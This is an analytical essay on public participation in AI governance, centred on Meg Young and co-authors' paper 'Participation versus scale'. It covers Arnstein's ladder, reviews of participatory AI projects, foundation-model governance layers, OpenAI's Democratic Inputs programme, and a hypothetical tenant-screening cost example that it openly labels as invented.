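# "Participation versus Scale": Meg Young and co-authors on public participation in AI

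## Public participation in AI before 2024

Participatory AI is work that gives people outside the developing organisation a say in the design, evaluation, deployment or governance of AI systems. These people may be users, drivers whose number plates a police camera reads, or workers whose output an employer's software tracks. Researchers call the people a system affects, whether or not they use it, the "impacted community". Interest in participatory AI grew quickly among researchers, companies and regulators in the early 2020s, a development known as the participatory turn.

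In April 2024 the online journal First Monday published *Participation versus scale*, by Meg Young, Upol Ehsan and colleagues. The paper examines the mismatch between local, community-based methods of participation and commercial AI systems that are each used in many countries and for many purposes. The seven authors describe three tensions (over who develops a system, who counts as the public, and why public input has value) and argue that investment could ease them. They could assume that readers knew a typology from American city planning, several traditions of participatory research, and studies and critiques published from 2020 to 2023.

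### Arnstein's ladder

The typology comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme that funded the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. The article defines participation as a redistribution of power that lets people excluded from politics and the economy share in setting goals, allocating money and running programmes.

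The ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much of that power residents hold. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are "nonparticipation" because officials use meetings to engineer support or to correct residents' attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism" because residents can hear and speak, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where residents negotiate as equals, hold a majority of the votes, or run the programme themselves.

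Arnstein drew examples of both consultation and delegated power from New Haven, Connecticut. Officials there called a meeting to consult residents of the Hill neighbourhood on a Model Cities proposal they had not helped write. Two officials ran the meeting, and nobody from a Hill group sat on the stage. About 300 residents "voted" by raising their hands for or against items such as a health clinic, which an observer likened to asking who favours motherhood. The officials did not have to act on the results.

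The residents then demanded control of the programme and got much of it. They set up a neighbourhood corporation, and the city delegated the preparation of the whole plan to it. The city also passed on $110,000 of its $117,000 federal planning grant so that the corporation could hire its own planners and consultants. The corporation held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed the plan. This is delegated power rather than citizen control, because the city council kept a final veto, as councils did in every Model Cities programme.

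Funding probably matters as much as seats on decision-making bodies. Arnstein thought that partnership worked best where a residents' group could pay its leaders and hire and fire its own technicians. She also noted that her ladder leaves out obstacles such as poor communities' lack of infrastructure and knowledge. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so only after residents made angry demands.

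Arnstein warned that her ladder might need 150 rungs to describe the real world, and that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder is also harder to apply to AI, because every case in her article has a bounded place and a population that somebody could, in principle, invite to a meeting, while a commercial AI model often has neither.

### Three traditions

Projects described as participatory can have very little in common. In *Participatory AI?* (2025), Young attributes this to their different origins and distinguishes three traditions.

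Community-based participatory research and the closely related participatory action research developed in fields such as education, social work and urban planning. Researchers invite the people most directly affected by a policy or project to take part, and aim to give them control over decisions, starting with which problem to solve. The results tend to be small, custom-built systems that depend on lasting partnerships, such as those between a university and a neighbourhood organisation. Young concedes that these methods are hard to apply to commercial AI, which affects countless communities at once.

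Participatory design began in the Scandinavian labour movement of the 1970s as a way to give workers more control over the technology they worked with. In Young's account, it has since drifted towards improving products. The participants are now often users, who decide how to fit an existing product to a particular setting, such as how a large language model should behave in a different culture. Companies find this easy to accommodate, so the method is easily adopted in different settings. But users who are invited only after the product exists have little chance to question its purpose, and people who are affected by it without using it may not be invited at all.

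Deliberative democracy comes from political philosophy, and its best-known method is the citizens' assembly. Organisers draw a random sample of the general public, stratified to resemble the population, and ask its members to work through their disagreements in discussion. They aim for a decision that the wider public can regard as legitimate. This method has by far the widest reach. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run forums with thousands of participants from around the world. They have asked participants, among other things, whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young objects that such exercises yield very general answers, and that the views of people with little at stake can dilute those of the people most affected.

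The three suggest a trade-off between how far a method reaches and how much its participants decide. Young's account is not neutral, since the essay later urges developers to begin with the people a system is most likely to harm. Three is also a simplification. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, count nine traditions. They include social choice theory, which matters a good deal for AI and mathematically combines people's rankings of a set of options. Experts usually draw up the options in advance, so a participant who wants something else has no way to express it.

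### What developers were doing in 2023

To find out how much say participants had in practice, Delgado and colleagues collected 80 research papers from computing and AI conferences, each describing an AI system designed with participatory methods. For each project, they asked why it sought participation, what was open to discussion, who took part, and in what form. They placed the answers on a scale from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the process.

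Most of the projects sat at the consulting end.

| What participants could do, or how they took part | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Help shape the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Give input on the model itself (its type, features, objective or decision thresholds) | 8 of 80 |
| Join through selection by the project's leaders | 74 of 80 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 of 80 |
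| State preferences or values, for example in surveys, interviews or role-play | 68 of 80 |
| Do so on one occasion only | 57 of those 68 |

No project let participants reject AI as the solution. This finding is partly an artefact of the search, which looked for papers about designing AI systems. A project that ended with a community's refusal might never have led to such a paper. The search also left out reports by policy institutes and articles in human-computer interaction journals, where longer community partnerships may be more common. Even so, the people running these projects chose to describe them as participatory, so AI development in general was presumably less open than these projects were.

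Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of these papers' authors to an interview, and 12 accepted. Most wanted to give participants more power than they had managed to. They blamed timelines, funding, management targets and, in universities, the pressure to publish. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," said one industry practitioner, who added that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a token exercise can crowd out a more serious one or entrench whoever already holds power.

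Teams commonly saved time by using proxies. Some asked teachers to speak for children, or hired actors to play patients. Others left contact with participants to user experience specialists, so the engineers hardly met them. A few trained a model on people's stated preferences and let the model vote on their behalf. A project on allocating resources revealed a problem with this last approach, because participants' priorities changed while they were still answering the questions. Some first considered their own access but later weighed poverty rates. A model trained on their early answers would have reflected views they no longer held.

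Academic papers contain little about the companies that build the most widely used AI systems. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held 12 interviews between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine were with practitioners at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large firms, and three were with outside experts.

The interviewees approved of participation, some as a duty to society and some as good business. Few could describe doing any. The method they mentioned most was consultation with people outside the company, generally subject experts and not members of the public. The obstacles were mostly organisational:

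- Participation costs time and money, its benefits are hard to quantify, and few staff have training in it. One interviewee ranked it below work on making language models truthful.
- No team owns it. Interested individuals work in isolation, and their employers don't reward the effort.
- Companies see a risk in publishing what they did, because the methods might count as intellectual property or attract bad press.
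- Staff worry about exploiting the people they consult, sometimes with reason. One recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

The technology itself also made participation difficult. Product teams found it fairly easy to get useful comments because participants could picture the product, but with general-purpose systems nobody could say where the model would be used or whom it would affect. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models at a high level. The session lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. This is how staff inside a lab experience the difficulty of scale, and more money would not obviously remove it.

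Groves and colleagues conducted only twelve interviews. They sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in the subject. They infer that the labs made little use of participatory methods, but allow that some interviewees may not have mentioned confidential work. The bias in the sample strengthens the finding, if anything, since even interested people reported little use of these methods.

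According to *To be truly participative*, a later essay on the OECD's AI blog, every major AI lab now conducts some form of public consultation. The essay also argues that participation mostly remains on the informing and consultation rungs of Arnstein's ladder, but this claim relies heavily on the same 80-project review, so it provides little independent confirmation.

### Participation washing and scale thinking

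Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation washing", in which companies present weak or extractive consultation as if they were sharing power. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work is the least familiar of the three. Machine learning already depends on enormous numbers of participants: the photographers whose pictures fill image datasets, the low-paid workers who label them, and the web users who prove they are human by classifying street scenes. Most of them never agreed to help and receive nothing. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out, and pay those who stay. They ask organisers of consultations to design each one for its own setting. Participation as justice means long partnerships in which communities gain real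 influence, and they doubt that a company selling a product can sustain such partnerships.

"Participation versus Scale" argues that early public input counts for less and less as a product spreads. A company consults people in one setting and builds what it learns into the product. It then expands into new settings without repeating the consultation, because its business model requires each additional market to cost very little. To keep involving people properly as the product grows, the company needs fresh participation and a budget for it. Young and colleagues later made a much larger case for that kind of spending.

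Hanna and Park (2020) are less accommodating. *Against Scale* criticizes "scale thinking", the habit, which they see throughout the technology industry, of treating the capacity to grow as a system's most important property. They define scalability as a system's ability to expand without substantial change to itself or its basic elements. Scale thinking rests on the beliefs that scalability is morally good, that designing for it requires quantification, and that designers achieve it by isolating and manipulating a system's measurable core elements. This approach requires users to be much alike, because a varied public would need many different solutions, and it disadvantages people who don't fit.

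Hanna and Park offer an alternative in Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual aid network in Brooklyn that distributed food and money during the 2020 pandemic. Its volunteer programmers declined to build for growth. They looked for tools that would help volunteers notice differences between neighbours, such as whether they were elderly, had a weak immune system or lived with children. They also expected roles to change, so that a donor one week might need groceries the next.

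Hanna and Park define a scalable system as one that grows without changing. Under this definition, participation and scale conflict almost automatically, because the point of asking people is to change the system in response. How deep the conflict is depends on the definition, and Young and colleagues later adopted a different one. The Brooklyn example shows how a group can choose to stay local, but it offers little help to someone who wants a say over a system that millions of people already use.

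### How the paper came to print

Several of the paper's authors worked at Data & Society, a research institute. In October 2023 it published *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power*, an essay that cites both Arnstein and Sloane and colleagues. In it, the institute complains that technology companies consult people mainly on whether a product is easy to use, and that nobody invited the unions of teachers, artists or writers to help shape ChatGPT. The institute also commits to participation from the earliest stages of its own research and announces a series of events. At the first event, Michele Gilman, a legal scholar and later a co-author of *Participation versus scale*, was to discuss a policy brief on public participation with the computer scientist Harini Suresh.

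The essay also mentions the new Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which starts its evaluations of AI systems from the questions and concerns of the people affected. Young, a senior researcher at the institute, became the lab's project director.

The paper appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday. Jenna Burrell, an affiliate of Data & Society, edited the issue with Jacob Metcalf, who directed the institute's programme on AI and was one of the paper's seven authors.

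The editors described the issue's origin to Justin Hendrix in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). After a conference rejected a paper of Burrell's about automated decisions, Burrell found other authors who had been unable to publish their work about power in AI and proposed that they publish together. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said that the editors had asked authors for the comments they had received elsewhere, and that many of these amounted to advice not to name power, or to be less negative about the field. In their introduction, Burrell and Metcalf draw on this experience to argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications.

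That may be right, though authors are not the best judges of why their own papers were rejected. Contributors who share a cause and review each other's work can sharpen an argument, but they are less likely than strangers to challenge its premises, and an editor of the issue co-wrote *Participation versus scale*. The editors were open about the process, but it makes publication in the issue weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than ordinary peer review would be.

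## The April 2024 paper and its argument

In *Participation versus scale*, Young and colleagues describe the tensions between local participation and commercial AI as "not irresolvable but contingent". On this view, the tensions come from the way companies, governments and funders have organised and paid for AI so far, and they could ease if those arrangements changed.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

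1. Academics, civil society groups and regulators want affected communities to have a central role in developing, evaluating and deploying AI.
2. The methods for giving them that role work locally, and still need adapting to commercial AI, which operates globally.
3. The two differ in how they distribute development, in which people count as the public, and in why anyone values the public's input.
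4. These differences aren't fixed, because commercial AI owes its reach to heavy investment in infrastructure.
5. Investment in infrastructure for participation could therefore extend its reach too.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Step 5 needs further support, because even if money bought reach for commercial AI, it might not be able to buy it for participation.

Young and colleagues count legal duties to consult civil society as participation, along with inclusive data labelling, co-design, and community input into algorithmic impact assessments (structured studies of whom an automated system affects, how, and what should change as a result). Their argument concerns commercial AI in general, so it applies to a program that scores job applicants as much as to a chatbot. The scoring program is probably the easier case, because it is at least possible to list the kinds of people it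 affects.

### The three tensions

**Centralised and distributed development.** Young later said that firms and governments tend to keep decisions at the centre and deploy a single system everywhere. Community-based methods leave decisions to a particular community. The two approaches conflict when a community asks for a change. If the developer alters the shared system, the change also reaches every other community, though none of them asked for it. If the developer makes a separate version, it has two systems to test, update and defend. A company with hundreds of versions would lose much of what made a single system profitable, so companies centralise partly for financial reasons.

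**Calculable and self-identified publics.** A calculable public is a group that a developer defines and counts, for example from user data or a demographic sample. A self-identified public, such as a tenants' association, forms around a shared concern and decides for itself who belongs.

ChatGPT's feedback buttons illustrate the calculable kind. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people in May 2023 and analysed the buttons. Users could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, tick a box about what was wrong, or compare the answer with a regenerated one. Every user had the same options, wherever they lived. Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that the design encourages quick, frequent, individual comments on performance and discourages discussion among users or feedback from groups. OpenAI can count these users precisely, but they never meet,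 and an association has no way to respond as a group.

The survey sample was young and mostly male, and Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited part of it through AI forums, so it is weak evidence of who clicks the buttons in general. Their conclusion about what the buttons allow doesn't depend much on the sample, but it is about the interface as it was then.

More ambitious exercises can have the same tendency. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation in generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, drew on interviews with some of the teams and identified several largely unspoken assumptions, including that publics should be representative. It is reasonable to want this because a self-identified public consists of people with the time and confidence to organise, and the people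 a system harms most may have neither. A random sample can reach some of them, though it brings the dilution that Young objects to.

**Instrumental and intrinsic value.** Companies often want public input because it improves the product. OpenAI, for instance, used feedback on ChatGPT's factual errors, together with other labelled data, to reduce such errors in GPT-4. When it launched ChatGPT, it also ran a competition for reports of risks and harms, with $500 in credits for each winner. The participatory tradition holds that people are entitled to a say over systems that affect them, whether or not the product improves. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023) includes this in its definition of public participation, which gives the people most likely to be affected influence over design and deployment, "including decision-making power".

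The two motives often lead to the same decisions. Young relies on this overlap in a later essay, arguing that affected communities support innovation by pointing developers to real problems. The motives diverge when a request would make the product less attractive to its buyers. For example, landlords pay for software that flags risky applicants, while an applicant with an old eviction on file would like the software to disregard it. A company that values input only instrumentally can ignore this request because the applicant isn't its customer.

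Money would probably help with some of these tensions more than others. It can pay for extra versions of a system and for outreach to groups that a user survey misses. It is much less clear that money changes why a company seeks public input, unless the funder can attach conditions.

### Scale as a measure of investment

People usually use "scale" to mean size. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, complain that lawmakers and judges treat it intuitively, mostly as "more" of something. Young and colleagues also define scale as "a measure of the infrastructural investments needed to extend a system across contexts".

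A chatbot can work in much the same way in Nairobi and Toronto. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who cite the paper, attribute this kind of sameness to massive investment in data centres, standardised software and policies, and global distribution networks. Without these, the chatbot would be a local system too. Young and colleagues think participation lacks comparable infrastructure, meaning the lasting funding, staff, organisations, tools and rules that would let people take part repeatedly and in many places. If that is right, most participatory projects are small mainly because of where money and institutions have gone, and their size is weak evidence about how large they could become. Measuring scale by investment, unlike Hanna and Park's definition of scalability, also leaves open whether a system should change from one place to the next.

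*Why millions can deliberate*, by Nick Vlahos, makes a parallel argument about democracy in general. It argues that the binding limit on mass deliberation is that societies treat democracy as "an after-hours activity" and participation as a luxury, rather than the number of people. This supports the idea that what looks like a limit of size can really be a limit of resources. It also suggests that removing the limit would cost much more than a fund for AI consultations, which can only partly help if people lack time because of how they earn a living.

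The comparison with commercial AI has some weak points. Companies built data centres because they expected to sell the output. A network of residents' panels produces nothing to sell, and some of its demands may reduce companies' sales. A society could still choose to invest in such panels, but the reasons for the lack of investment are fairly stable, and the market is unlikely to correct it.

A deeper worry is that investment in AI infrastructure has produced uniformity, whereas participation is useful largely because places differ. Cooper and Zafiroglu count ChatGPT's feedback buttons, and the systems that store and process the clicks, as an infrastructural investment in participation at scale. One kind of infrastructure for mass participation therefore already exists, but it falls on the commercial side of all three tensions because OpenAI controls it centrally, counts its users individually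 and uses the results to improve the product. The Democratic Inputs programme also involved real money, but Moats and Ganguly found that it rested on the assumptions that participation must be scalable, that its object was a single model, and that the goal was to extract abstract principles on which people agreed. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps run by someone other than technology companies.

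Young and colleagues could accept all of this. They want infrastructure that serves the participatory tradition's "commitment to shifting power", which a thumbs-down button doesn't do. But if that is the goal, the amount of investment matters less than what it pays for and who controls it, and the analogy with commercial AI is of little help in deciding either.

The paper's direct evidence consists of case studies in which infrastructural investment supported participation in AI design and governance. These cases suit the first half of its conclusion, that the tension between participation and scale can be resolved, because one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that it can't. The second half is that investment would let participation scale as commercial AI did. Case studies chosen to illustrate an argument can't establish this, because they can't provide the evidence needed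 on how often such investment works, what it costs, and whether it works with a weaker community organisation or a less willing developer.

A larger collection wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, since failed projects presumably leave the fewest records. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which presents an atlas of participatory AI projects, reports that their documentation is uneven. The atlas has separate fields for verification status and strength of evidence so that readers don't treat every entry as equally solid.

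Jacob Metcalf described the paper more modestly in the May 2024 podcast with Hendrix. Metcalf said the problem lies in AI systems with a "global claim", meaning a claim to be good for everyone and usable by anyone, and gave very large language models as the main example. Sociologists, social workers and anthropologists have spent years developing methods for learning what communities need and experience. Those methods are deliberately local because, in Metcalf's view, attention to specifics is a way of doing justice to people's lives. The paper's question is how to reach far more people and "yet not bulldoze over the differences".

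"We're not offering a solution," Metcalf said. The aim was to examine the tensions and offer provocations that might help others with gradual interventions and experiments. This is compatible with the published argument, since a problem can be shown to be solvable before anyone has solved it, but it is much less confident than a call to scale participation as companies scaled AI. Metcalf's closing advice to policymakers, "fund socio-technical research," was at least consistent with the emphasis on investment.

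Metcalf also spoke mainly of eliciting people's needs, interests and preferences. That counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however many people take part. An infrastructure could elicit preferences from millions of people without changing who makes the decisions.

### An invented example: tenant screening in 200 cities

Suppose a company sells landlords in 200 cities a tenant-screening tool, which scores people who apply to rent a home. In each city, 25 residents meet four times to examine the tool and recommend changes, for a total of 5,000 residents, 800 meetings and 20,000 attendances. The prices below are also invented, and the example is meant only to show which costs a shared toolkit and trained staff would reduce.

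| Cost | Each city works alone | Cities share a toolkit and training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining the tool, preparing test applications, planning the meetings | $4.0m ($20,000 per city) | $0.8m ($300,000 once, then $2,500 per city to adapt) |
| Training facilitators | $1.0m ($5,000 per city) | $0.3m ($100,000 once, then $1,000 per city) |
| Running the meetings | $0.6m ($750 per meeting) | $0.6m |
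| Finding residents and keeping them involved | $1.6m ($8,000 per city) | $1.6m |
| Paying residents | $2.0m ($100 per attendance) | $2.0m |
| Rooms, interpreters and childcare | $0.4m ($500 per meeting) | $0.4m |
| **Total** | **$9.6m** | **$5.7m** |

Sharing cuts the total by about 40%, from $480 to $285 per attendance. All of the saving comes from preparation and training. The other costs stay local because they pay for people's time in a particular place. This division seems realistic, though the prices are made up. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists training, facilitation, translation and sustained compensation among the things many participatory projects depend on, and a shared office can save a lot on only some of these. For example, it can translate a handbook once, but each meeting still needs its own interpreter. Recruitment is also hard to centralize. Kim, Balloli and colleagues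 studied recruitment for participatory AI projects and describe identifying, reaching and engaging the relevant groups as a practical challenge. A central office could write a good recruitment guide, but somebody in each city would still have to find the tenants the tool had rejected, including those who had since moved away.

Each additional city would cost $26,500 however large the programme became, while an additional copy of the software costs the company almost nothing. But revenue also grows with the number of cities, so participation may not need to be as cheap to expand as software. If the company screened two million applicants a year, a $5.7 million programme would cost $2.85 per application in the year it ran. The strongest point in favour of Young and colleagues' argument is probably that participation only has to remain affordable relative to the business it oversees, though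 someone has to make the business (or the public) pay.

Shared infrastructure could also keep track of what happened to the groups' recommendations, which 200 separate groups would struggle to do. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) examines a project in which community workshops and labelling informed a generative model for urban spaces. The project's documentation describes how the labels were used in training and evaluation, but provides no auditable link between particular feedback and particular changes to the system. A common register for the tenant-screening programme could list every recommendation beside the company's response, so residents in one city could see what the company had already conceded in another.

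It is harder to tell whether the programme would preserve what was local about the 200 groups. Suppose residents of one city want the tool to ignore eviction cases that the tenant won. Residents of a second city, which has many recent immigrants without a credit history, want it to count rent payments. Residents of a third want landlords to stop scoring applicants altogether. If the toolkit asks everyone to rank eight factors by fairness, the company can add up the results, but the third city's residents can't give their answer, and the second city's can give theirs only if rent payments are on the list. If the toolkit uses open discussion, residents can give all three answers, but the company receives 200 reports that it can't add up, and somebody has to choose among them.

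A real project ran into this problem on a smaller scale. *Making Doula Coordination Breakdowns Visible* (2026) describes the participatory design of DoulaConnect, a platform for doulas, who support people before, during and after childbirth. The designers wanted the platform to serve agencies with different caseloads and working conditions. They did not resolve how it could adapt to each agency without splitting into separate versions or ignoring the differences between agencies. They also noticed that a ranking exercise alone will never protect a minority of doulas who keep ranking a feature differently from the majority. The same would apply to tenants with eviction records, who might be outnumbered in each of the 200 cities and would then still be outvoted when the results were added up.

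Young and colleagues could best reply that infrastructure should standardise the support and leave the agenda to each city. They describe the three tensions as "opportunities for intervention", which suggests that the money could fund local settings, so that a city's residents decide whether the tool may use eviction records. Existing tenants' associations could fill some of the 25 places, and organisers could recruit people for the rest. The programme could also require the company to answer every recommendation in public, including a recommendation to withdraw.

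Some evidence suggests that shared tools can leave room for local choices. *Participatory AI: A Scandinavian Approach to Human-Centered AI* (2025) describes how Bilstrup and colleagues worked with teachers at one high school over a long period to design classroom activities and AI tools. They then ran workshops for teachers at other schools, who could remix the activities for their own lessons. Students annotate literary texts to train language models, and the project pools data from different classrooms to train more powerful models for the schools that contributed. Teachers have begun to upload their own datasets. All of this depends on someone paying to keep the tools available and robust enough for daily use, which is the kind of unglamorous spending Young and colleagues have in mind.

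But the teachers had an advantage over tenants because they largely decide what happens in their own classrooms. Landlords choose the screening tool, and the company owns it. *The urban right to AI* argues that residents' participation in municipal projects must be tied to commissioning and procurement, and warns that organisations can pick the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. A city has no procurement contract with a private landlord, so the equivalent would have to be a law or a licensing condition. Without one, landlords could keep using the tool even if residents of the third city attended all four meetings and agreed unanimously that nobody should score tenants.

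## Foundation models and legal power: responses later in 2024

Like *Participation versus scale*, three other papers deal with the mismatch between local participation and global AI. None of them cites that paper, so they are not replies to it. They also share some of the same background, since all three cite Sloane and colleagues on participation washing, so their agreement with it is weaker support than three independent confirmations would be.

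### The participatory ceiling

Young is one of three joint lead authors of the first paper, *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (May 2024). In it, Suresh, Gray and colleagues ask whether communities can have a real say over a foundation model, a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.

The paper reviews existing efforts to bring public input into these models. It grades them on Delgado and colleagues' scale, from consultation to ownership.

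Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives people the least say. Crowd workers or contractors compare two of a model's outputs and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its predictions as the reward when training the first model further. The workers usually have no other way to influence the model, and the developer decides what the exercise is for.

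Other efforts ask the public for rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by the AI company Anthropic, a representative sample of 1,000 US adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. Anthropic kept the principles with high agreement and dropped the divisive ones, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first. It then trained a model on the remaining principles. Like the outnumbered doulas, a small minority has little influence in such a vote.

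In red teaming, outside experts try to make a model misbehave. They may spend weeks testing it and discuss their findings with the developer, but the developer still decides what to change. Some researchers work with a particular group, such as disabled people or artists, and usually produce guidelines or a test for models. One of these projects, Ubuntu-AI, came closest to sharing power. Its team proposed a dataset that African artists would build together and license to developers for payment.

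Suresh and colleagues attribute the generally low grades to a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far impacted communities can shape a model meant for almost universal use. They give two causes, the first of which is corporate control. A company answers to its shareholders, has little legal liability for what others do with its model, and risks public criticism if it gives an advocacy group a formal role.

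The second cause is universality. Participatory methods rely on what people know about their own surroundings, but a universal model isn't built for any particular setting. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it matters more that a model is respectful or that it conveys clear intentions. The teacher could say much more about the risks of a tutoring program in their own classroom. Replacing the company with a university, a government or an open-source group wouldn't solve this problem, because the new operator would also have to run the model centrally, and each community would still compete with a vast number of others for the operator's attention.

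The review is good evidence that current efforts share little power, but it can't show that every possible effort would fail. That broader claim rests on the argument about universality, which depends heavily on what "meaningful" means. If influence is meaningful only when it reflects a local context, a universal model rules it out almost by definition. But voters influence national laws that apply in every town, and most people would call that influence meaningful.

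### Three layers

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation out of the base model, or "foundation", and into two layers above it, the "subfloor" and the "surface". The subfloor consists of shared technical infrastructure, norms and governance for one domain, and its owners would mostly be bodies such as non-profits, unions or local governments. The surface is a specific use. The paper works through hypothetical cases in clinical care, journalism and financial services. Each case starts from existing uses of language models, and the authors discussed each with an expert in the field.

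In the clinical case, a program listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record.

At the foundation layer, a company supplies the general models and must keep them working and respond to demands from the layers above. It is badly placed to find the errors that matter most here, because they depend on a combination of dialect, region, ethnicity and medical history.

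At the subfloor, patient organisations pool recordings and knowledge of risks. One in a predominantly Black community records speakers of African American Language and asks Black midwives which harms to look for in maternity care. Another, for Asian American immigrants, records accents and idioms and flags mental health as a risk. Together they use the recordings to fine-tune (train further) a shared transcription model, and they audit it for both sets of risks. A single clinic would struggle to do this because it would have too little data on some dialects, and it might repeat work other clinics had already done.

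At the surface, patients and staff at one hospital read the audits and decide whether they want the program. If they do, they test it on the hospital's own patients. They make sure that patients can opt out, and that both patient and doctor can check a note before it enters the record.

The saving comes from sharing a toolkit, as 200 cities did in the tenant-screening example, but patient organisations would own this one. Somebody would have to pay them to build and maintain it, and the April paper's call for investment probably fits best here.

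The subfloor would still depend on the company. A fine-tuned model inherits the weaknesses of its base model, and if the company replaced the base model, the organisations would presumably have to repeat their tuning and audits. Suresh and colleagues also point out that the layers make it less clear who is responsible. If a wrong transcript led to a wrong prescription, the company, the patient organisations and the hospital could each blame the others. A subfloor that covered something very broad, such as the whole English language, could bring back the centralisation it was supposed to avoid.

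### "Intractable" and "contingent"

According to the May paper, it is "intractable" for impacted communities to meaningfully shape a foundation model intended for universal use. In April, Young and colleagues had described the tensions between participation and commercial AI as contingent and "not irresolvable". Young co-wrote both papers, which appear to contradict each other.

The April and May claims can both be true if they are about different things. The May claim is about a single model that one central developer intends for nearly every use. The April claim is about commercial AI as a whole, including the institutions around it and the choice of which systems to build. Societies could fund other institutions, and they don't have to run everything on a few universal models. But once a developer has built such a model, no single community can do much to shape it directly. On this reading,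 the subfloor is an example of the infrastructure called for in the April paper.

This reconciliation concedes a great deal, because it means investment can spread participation across hospitals, newsrooms and banks without bringing it into the foundation model itself. The developer still chooses the training data and the default behaviour, and decides whether to build the model at all. Communities can adapt or refuse what they receive, but only where an organisation stands between the model and its users. Someone who asks a general chatbot about vaccines at home has no such organisation, and therefore no subfloor.

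The journalism case suggests that "intractable" is slightly too strong. In this case, a union such as the NewsGuild brings writers and publishers together to demand, on copyright grounds, that AI developers remove their work from the training data or pay for a licence. If they succeeded, they would change the foundation model itself, which is supposed to be out of reach. They could do this because they have a legal claim and an organisation to pursue it. Most impacted communities have no such claim. A tenant, for example, has no copyright in an eviction record.

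### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs

OpenAI aimed its Democratic Inputs programme at the foundation layer. Its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people in its experiment.

The company argued that the law leaves many questions about AI behaviour open, such as when a chatbot should criticise a public figure or give medical advice. "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions," it wrote. It wanted online procedures that could scale, and accepted that they would lose some benefits of meeting in person. The results would not bind the company, at least for now, and it described the programme as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

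OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 that applied, found. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines with US participants on several subjects, including vaccine information, and every guideline had the support of over 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. The company also listed problems: opinions sometimes changed from day to day, people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and speech-recognition tools worked poorly for several Filipino languages.

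The vaccine guidelines are useful evidence against a very low ceiling on participation, because a general chatbot needs some policy on vaccines and people who disagree about politics agreed on one. But the guidelines were not binding, so they provide little evidence about power.

Moats and Ganguly studied the call and the teams' reports, interviewed four of the ten teams, and heard from two others by email. They cite Suresh and colleagues with approval, but not the April paper. They identify six assumptions that most of the projects shared and look for alternatives, several of which came from the teams.

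| Assumption | An alternative |
| --- | --- |
| Participation must be scalable | Start with a small group that has a task in common |
| Its object is a single, general model | Ubuntu-AI designed an image generator for African artists that could trace outputs to the work they drew on, so that the artists could be credited or paid |
| One form of participation suits everyone | Inclusive.AI tried several voting methods with disabled people in the US and people in the Global South |
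| The aim is to extract abstract principles | Case Law for AI Policy asked people to choose between responses to specific situations |
| The principles need consensus | Recursive Public mapped the range of opinions |
| Participants should be representative | Inclusive.AI deliberately recruited groups that a representative sample might neglect |

Moats and Ganguly praise the teams' ingenuity and their efforts to involve people whom AI developers had usually left out. The teams were mostly happy with the programme and said that OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. Many also had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results.

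Moats and Ganguly instead recommend "bringing participation *down* to scale", which means designing it around a particular community and its problems. They tried this in an informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. The teachers used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. Moats and Ganguly expected complaints about Western examples, such as a grammar question about a fox, but the teachers didn't mind. One teacher did point out that students could start to predict the quiz if ChatGPT gave similar questions to teachers all over the country.

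One session is only an illustration, but a good one, because a poll about general principles would be unlikely to reveal this worry. The worry is also about scale, since a teacher in Kolkata can notice that questions may repeat, but only someone who can see the model's output for thousands of schools can check. Small groups may therefore be better at finding problems than at solving them, and their findings still have to reach the developer.

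OpenAI eventually changed some of its rules in response to public input. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample responses to sensitive prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. This figure may be somewhat too high. The company used a model to apply the Spec to the responses, and it had previously trained that model on data about human preferences, so some agreement was to be expected.

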